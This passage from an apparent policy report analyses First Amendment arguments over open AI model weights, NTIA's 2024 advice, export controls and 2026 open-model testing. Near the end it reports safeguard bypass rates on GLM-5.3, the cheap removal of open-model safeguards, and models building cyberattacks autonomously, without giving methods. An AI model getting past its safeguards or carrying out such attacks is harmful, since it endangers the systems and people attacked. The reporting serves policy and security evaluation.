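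Rozenshtein argued that weights do not count as speech merely because people can learn something from them. He borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had criticised *Junger* on this point. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein also did not think the resemblance between weights and scientific data was decisive, since most people who download weights want to run the model, not study it.

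Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But most people use models through a company's website without needing the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

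Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for a typical commercial release, partly because CDT had already conceded that nobody can read weights. His argument is harder to apply to a university team that publishes a small model with a paper so that colleagues can examine its internals. Those weights are part of a scientific exchange, which the signers said they wanted to protect. A broad control would cover that team as well as the large companies, which would make it easier to challenge.

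### Rulings and scholarship since 2024

American courts appear not to have ruled yet on whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The closest recent decision concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that forbids anyone to give computer files for 3D-printing firearms to unlicensed residents of the state. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is protected speech.

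Krause rejected that argument in a February 2026 opinion for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey. Code can be speech, but the First Amendment does not cover code that is purely functional. A court must ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. The company lost because it had not given enough facts to answer these questions. Krause also used Kerr's article and criticised the comparison in *Junger* between code and a musical score, because code, unlike a score, can carry out a task by itself.

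Applied to weights, this test would probably favour Rozenshtein's view of commercial releases but could still protect the university team. It also requires the publisher to show that the First Amendment applies. The ruling may not be final. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Such an order shows that at least one justice is interested, but the Court may still decline the case.

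Legal scholars have argued mostly about what models produce. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, holds that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, both because people have a right to receive information and because developers make editorial choices when they train a model. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive it. If they are right, CDT's argument from users' rights fails, but CDT could lose even if Barthold is right about outputs. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, accept that users may have rights to a model's outputs but still classify sharing the weights as conduct, because they consider the weights an operating component that people do not use to communicate.

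Courts have also begun to consider the milder policies on CDT's list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that a federal court found the law probably does not violate the First Amendment. The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection, much as CDT had expected for such rules. xAI has appealed.

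Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined whether a licensing system for powerful models could survive in court. Scher works at MIRI, which supports controls. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection and to include clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. CDT had asked for much the same safeguards if the government chose licensing. Mark and Scher also concluded that agencies would need a new law from Congress, a more immediate obstacle than the First Amendment.

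### Future models and who must prove what

CDT could not rule out that some future open model would add serious risk, and it wanted the government to watch for one. The Center for AI Policy also asked for better monitoring.

The two sides disagreed about how much weight to give dangers that nobody had yet observed. CDT doubted that abilities appear as suddenly as some researchers feared, because jumps in test scores can vanish when performance is scored with a different measure. It also thought that stronger models would help defenders, and that nobody had explained how an AI system would gain control of the physical resources needed to cause a catastrophe. These were fair reasons to question confident predictions of disaster, but they are less reassuring to an official deciding about a particular release, who needs to know whether the model can do a dangerous task, even if that ability developed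 gradually.

The First Amendment dispute could decide who bears the burden of proof. If courts treat weights as speech, the government must justify any restriction, and *Junger* would require it to show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", which is close to the evidence the signers wanted. If weights are not speech, Congress would be much freer to put the burden on developers, as it does on companies that want to sell new drugs.

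Even if speech protection applied, the government would not have to wait for a disaster to act. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They think a court could extend this reasoning to a model that helps people make biological weapons, but are less sure that a court would extend it to the loss of human control over AI.

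## What NTIA recommended and what followed

NTIA gave Biden its advice on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open models for now, but to monitor them closely and prepare to act. In its announcement, NTIA (2024) stressed the advice against immediate restrictions and presented the recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

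### The options NTIA weighed

NTIA compared three policies. Officials could restrict the weights of certain models through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. They could monitor open models and build the ability to respond. Or they could accept openness, and perhaps promote it with subsidies and government purchasing.

Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to build a weapon. But they would slow safety research and might push investment abroad, and the risk would persist if other countries kept publishing such models. Simply accepting openness would burden developers least, but the government would learn little about emerging dangers. NTIA chose monitoring, although it warned that this could waste public money without reducing risk much. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of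 these risks, so much of its advice concerned hiring experts and developing tests.

NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to find out whether one was justified. This is a good reason to leave existing models available, but a weaker reason to allow the release of a much more capable model, since officials could first learn about it through structured access.

### Which risks counted

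NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test but defined it more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues had. A risk had to meet three conditions:

1. Its size differs between models with open weights and similar models with closed weights.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond what already published models pose. NTIA considered this most relevant to policies that restrict weights, because such policies do little about models people already have.

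NTIA noted that people make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults with models far smaller than 10 billion parameters. The size limit therefore left a harm with some of the best evidence behind it largely outside the inquiry. Wallace and colleagues' later objection about a series of small steps also applies to the third condition.

NTIA addressed MIRI's main worry, the loss of human control over AI, in an endnote. It called the risk speculative and said that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That judgment was about the systems of 2024 and needed revisiting as agents improved.

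NTIA accepted that proof that a model was dangerous might come only after its release, so it told officials to watch "leading indicators", chiefly the abilities of the best closed models.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA first recommended that the government gather evidence. The government would encourage audits of leading closed models and require them where the law allowed. It would also decide which open models needed testing before release. For each serious risk, it would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

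They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA was willing to use training compute as a first step in selecting models for scrutiny, but listed it as only one of ten factors, along with training data, measured abilities and the number of users. NTIA cited Llama 3 8B to show how quickly a numerical limit can become outdated. The model was too small to meet the executive order's definition, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

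Once the evidence crossed a threshold, officials could restrict access to a class of models, require a licence before release, or tell hosting platforms not to carry certain weights. They could also take steps that don't restrict models, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

An appendix illustrates the process with the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. The columns of its table give the training the person would still need, and the rows show where they could get the materials.

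| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

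Option 0 is to do nothing. Option 1 is to restrict open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. Option 2 is to restrict materials, and option 3 is to put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with sensitive data.

Suppose testers find that someone with a specialised master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials that specialty suppliers sell without legal restrictions. The grid's entry for this case is "1 or 2", so officials would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If they regulated the materials heavily, the case would drop to the bottom row, where the recommendation is to do nothing. If a later model helped hobbyists make the weapon, the case would move one column to the left, where the only option is to restrict models.

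NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as a set of actual thresholds. The grid makes the signers' preference for acting at choke points concrete. Unlike their test, though, it has officials judge how much a model helps without considering whether open weights add anything to what a closed model offers. It also leaves out a model's benefits, which NTIA elsewhere told officials to consider.

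### How much influence did the letter have?

The outcome was close to what the signers had requested. NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions, adopted a marginal-risk test, told officials to consider acting downstream of the weights, and supported public funding for open research.

NTIA cited the letter in two endnotes. Endnote 30 gives it as an example of support for a marginal-risk assessment, and endnote 192 quotes its claim that open models help with reproducible research. But endnote 30 also quotes many others who urged the same test, including Microsoft, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and Stanford researchers. Four of the letter's signers, CDT, Mozilla, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, appear there for their separate comments. The endnote even includes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted the government to prepare export controls. NTIA had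 asked how open models compare with closed ones before any of these groups wrote. Nobody can isolate the letter's effect, and NTIA might well have reached the same conclusion without it.

Safety advocates also got some of what they wanted. NTIA left open the possibility of licensing, access limits and compulsory audits, and its main recommendation was the kind of monitoring the Center for AI Policy had favored. But it did not accept MIRI's view that developers should have to show a model is safe before publishing it. NTIA wrote that restrictions would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk."

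That puts the burden of proof on the government, but NTIA did not make clear how strong the proof must be. In one passage, officials may restrict model weights when the risks "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits, and in another, the risks must "substantially outweigh" them. An official with incomplete evidence of a catastrophic risk could reach opposite decisions depending on which phrase they applied.

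### The policymaking runway

NTIA's plan depends on having time to act after a capability appears in a leading closed model and before it appears in an open-weight one. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway," and restrictions work best during it.

In 2024, NTIA received widely varying estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at around 1.5 years, and MIRI put it at about two. Stability AI, which develops open models, said Llama 2 had taken about eight months to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Falcon-180B had taken about ten to surpass it. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI pointed out that open developers' progress depended on funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw. The estimates varied partly because researchers can measure the lag only for abilities that open models have already matched, and must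 guess about the rest.

The gap in 2026 is shorter than the advocates thought. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, found a longer gap, placing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

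The gap also depends on the skill. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI (2026), its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, but its hacking abilities were similar to those of one from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model and estimated a hacking gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its figure on the newer GLM-5.3.

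These groups use different tests, so the figures don't show a steady decline during 2026. But all of the 2026 estimates are shorter than the nine months NTIA's own inquiry took, from Biden's order to the published report. If a government began a similar inquiry when a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model, it would probably finish after the ability was available for download. Testing closed models before their release, as NTIA suggested, would let officials start earlier.

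### Export controls and open models since 2025

Commerce did propose export controls on model weights, but it exempted open ones. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model would achieve little if anyone could download a better one. The signers' main fear had not come true, and BIS's reasoning for the second exemption was much like their marginal-risk test.

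On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted NTIA's nonbinding recommendations and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the export rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly than NTIA had. It left the decision to publish with developers, told the government to create a supportive environment, and argued that American open models could become global standards. NTIA's new task was to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan still provided for monitoring, directing CAISI to evaluate advanced AI systems, including foreign ones, for national-security risks.

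Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the order required a licence for any foreign person to access them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. The episode showed how fast the government could act against a closed model, but no such order could have the same effect on weights people had already downloaded.

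American companies worried that open models would be next. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others published an open letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). CDT had made a similar argument about foreign developers in 2024. That argument is stronger now because most of the capable open models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

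Officials in Washington have therefore turned to open models from abroad, a problem that neither side gave much attention in 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating Chinese models in April 2026 and reported in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American businesses were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. The committees compared this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argued that a model may be harder to remove than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

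The committees first recommend building an American alternative. Their other groups of recommendations cover tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing the illicit copying of American models' abilities, and setting lasting rules with allies. The signers also requested public support for American open models, but their reasons were research and competition, while the committees' reason is national security.

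The executive branch had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). It also had not used the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, to punish Chinese developers for copying. Z.ai was already on the list, which limits what Americans may send to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models.

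### Did the government build the monitoring?

The government has built part of what NTIA recommended. CAISI tests important open models and often estimates how far they trail the frontier, which in effect measures how much time there is to prepare before open models catch up. Some of this testing happens before the weights are published. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as an online service from 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the latest leading models. If the result had been worse, the government would have had only four days to respond before the planned release date, and Moonshot was outside American jurisdiction.

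The most important missing part is the link between a test result and a decision. CAISI's assessments describe what a model can do, but the government does not appear to have published thresholds that would trigger a response. American open models seem to face less scrutiny than closed ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that they are exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains thresholds of the kind NTIA proposed. The exemption seems inconsistent with NTIA's advice that some open models be tested before release.

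In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In August Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

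Anthropic researchers then tested the model and found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), that it too could build complete attacks autonomously. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, though CAISI's ranking independently supports the finding about hacking ability. The bypass rates matter less than they seem to, because users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway, for a few thousand dollars according to the House committees.

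The committees also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This comes closer than anything available in 2024 to the evidence of real harm that the signers wanted. But it does not show the marginal risk, which depends on whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or ordinary tools.

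NTIA's process would have given officials a reason to consider acting on GLM-5.3, but few useful ways to restrict it. NTIA had warned that American restrictions would not remove a risk if other countries kept publishing model weights. The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were more useful for defence. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, chose which organisations got early access to Mythos Preview. Those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had an open model of similar ability.
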